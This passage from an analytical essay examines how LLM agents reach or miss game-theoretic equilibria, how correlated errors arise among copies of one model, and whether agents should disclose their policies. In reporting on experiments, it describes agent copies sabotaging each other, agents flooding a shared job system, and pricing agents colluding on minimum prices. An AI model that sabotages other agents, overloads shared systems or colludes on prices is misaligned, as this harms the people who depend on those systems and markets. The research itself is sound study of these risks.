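Other simulations give more direct reasons for caution. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes self-interested customers who kept approaching sellers even when they earned less on average than they would have by staying out. Customers who overlook such an obvious alternative aren't best-responding, even if the market looks stable. In *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), sellers' profits did not consistently rise or fall as the researchers varied the sellers' incentives. The simulation still produced precise prices and welfare figures,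 which readers could easily mistake for the equilibrium of a market whose sellers respond to profit.

Agents can also depart from the usual prediction by cooperating. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents told to maximise their rewards over several rounds tended to raise the joint total instead of moving towards the Nash equilibrium, often citing fairness. The agents may still have been playing an equilibrium, since cooperation can be one when players expect to meet again. Checking this would require calculating what an agent could gain by deviating, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did for pricing programs.

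### What copies of one model have in common

The theorem for stochastic games requires the game to be symmetric, and running agents on the same model, as many deployments do, does not by itself make their game symmetric. If one copy of Claude is buying a bicycle from another, the two have different actions and opposite interests in the price. A game may also be symmetric when the agents run on unrelated models, for example if they compete for time on the same server.

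A shared model could help with other conditions, since copies are likely to consider similar policies and react similarly to failure. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents played a stag hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but an agent that cooperates does badly if others don't. Without messages, groups drawn from four model families never coordinated. In a setting with coalitions from the same family, the coordination rate was 52%.

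The theorem also relies on agents drawing new policies independently, which similar agents may not do. The three ice-cream vendors, for example, do best on three different beaches. If each independently picks a beach at random, they all choose different ones with probability 6/27, or 22%, but this never happens if they always make the same pick. Copies of a language model fall somewhere in between because they choose their words partly at random. The random search can still succeed as long as every combination of policies remains possible, but it may take much longer.

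Anthropic's experiments contain several examples of such crowding. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents flooded a shared system that could process only a limited number of jobs. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Sending more requests may have been each agent's best response to a crowded queue, which would make the flood an equilibrium, but the published results don't include what a more restrained agent would have achieved.

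Forecasting offers a way to measure the overlap. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation ρ, they carry about as much independent information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent.

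Using different developers' models may not solve this. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong on one dataset, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and more accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This result is harder to interpret, because some of the correlation comes from events that nobody could predict. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw.

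One advantage of correlated errors is that they would keep a group of satisficing agents at an equilibrium for longer. Suppose each of ten agents judges its own performance correctly 90% of the time. All ten are right at once only 35% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 90% of the time if they always err together. However, when agents with fully correlated errors did leave the equilibrium, they would all leave at once.

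Agents that see each other's opinions can become even more alike. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) models each agent's choice as depending on its own bias and a pull towards the majority. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the pull stayed the same or grew with group size, while the bias tended to shrink. Sharing a base model therefore seems to give agents some of the similarity that helps them match, along with correlated errors, but it doesn't give them the symmetry in the theorem.

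### Disclosing and verifying policies

If agents struggle because they can't see each other's policies, one remedy is to reveal them, which in theory can change the equilibrium. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose Ann and Bob submit identical programs that can read each other's code. Each program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Ann and Bob then earn 2 each. If Ann switched to any other program, Bob's would defect and she would earn at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in the choice of programs.

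Language-model agents are much harder to read than such a program. Flint and colleagues could tabulate a policy because their agents had only two words and a short memory. With ten words, the same table would need about 10 billion entries. Revealing the weights and instructions would be more compact, but behaviour also depends on context. Vaid's agents ran on the same model with the same rule against cheating, but whether nearly all of them cheated or nearly all were honest depended on what was in the shared record.

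A language model can write a program that acts on its behalf. Hayler and colleagues note that agents which choose each action directly have only an implicit policy, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret or modify. Other agents can inspect a program before they interact with it, although someone must still verify that the published program is the one running. A fixed program also lacks some of the flexibility that makes language models useful.

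Agents could instead disclose their goals. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon mistook each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other. Some runs ended in a truce after the agents realised that their instructions conflicted. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended that way, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Sharing the instructions at the start might have prevented much of the damage, but Anthropic did not report testing this.

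Disclosure is riskier when interests conflict. A buyer's agent in Project Deal announced in its first post that it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle. The seller's agent asked for $75 and they settled on $65, but a tougher seller could have used the buyer's limit to get a higher price. Openness can also undermine cooperation. The networks trained by Weis and colleagues ended up defecting against each other after receiving descriptions of their opponents. Among competing sellers, openness could make collusion easier. Anthropic's pricing agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and without one they matched each other's public prices to the penny.

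Narrower forms of verification avoid some of these drawbacks. Bansal and colleagues describe a payment protocol from Google in which agents carry cryptographically signed mandates for their transactions. Such a signature can help a seller check that a purchase was authorised without revealing how the buyer's agent chooses, so it doesn't help the seller predict what that agent will do next.

Developers could also announce how long a model version and its instructions will remain in use, and give notice before changing them. This limited disclosure would reveal no budgets or strategies, and it might help because the agents in the satisficing theorems only need each other's policies to stay fixed for a while. However, an agent's behaviour could still change within a task, and a developer who discovered a safety problem would have to break the promise or leave a faulty agent running.
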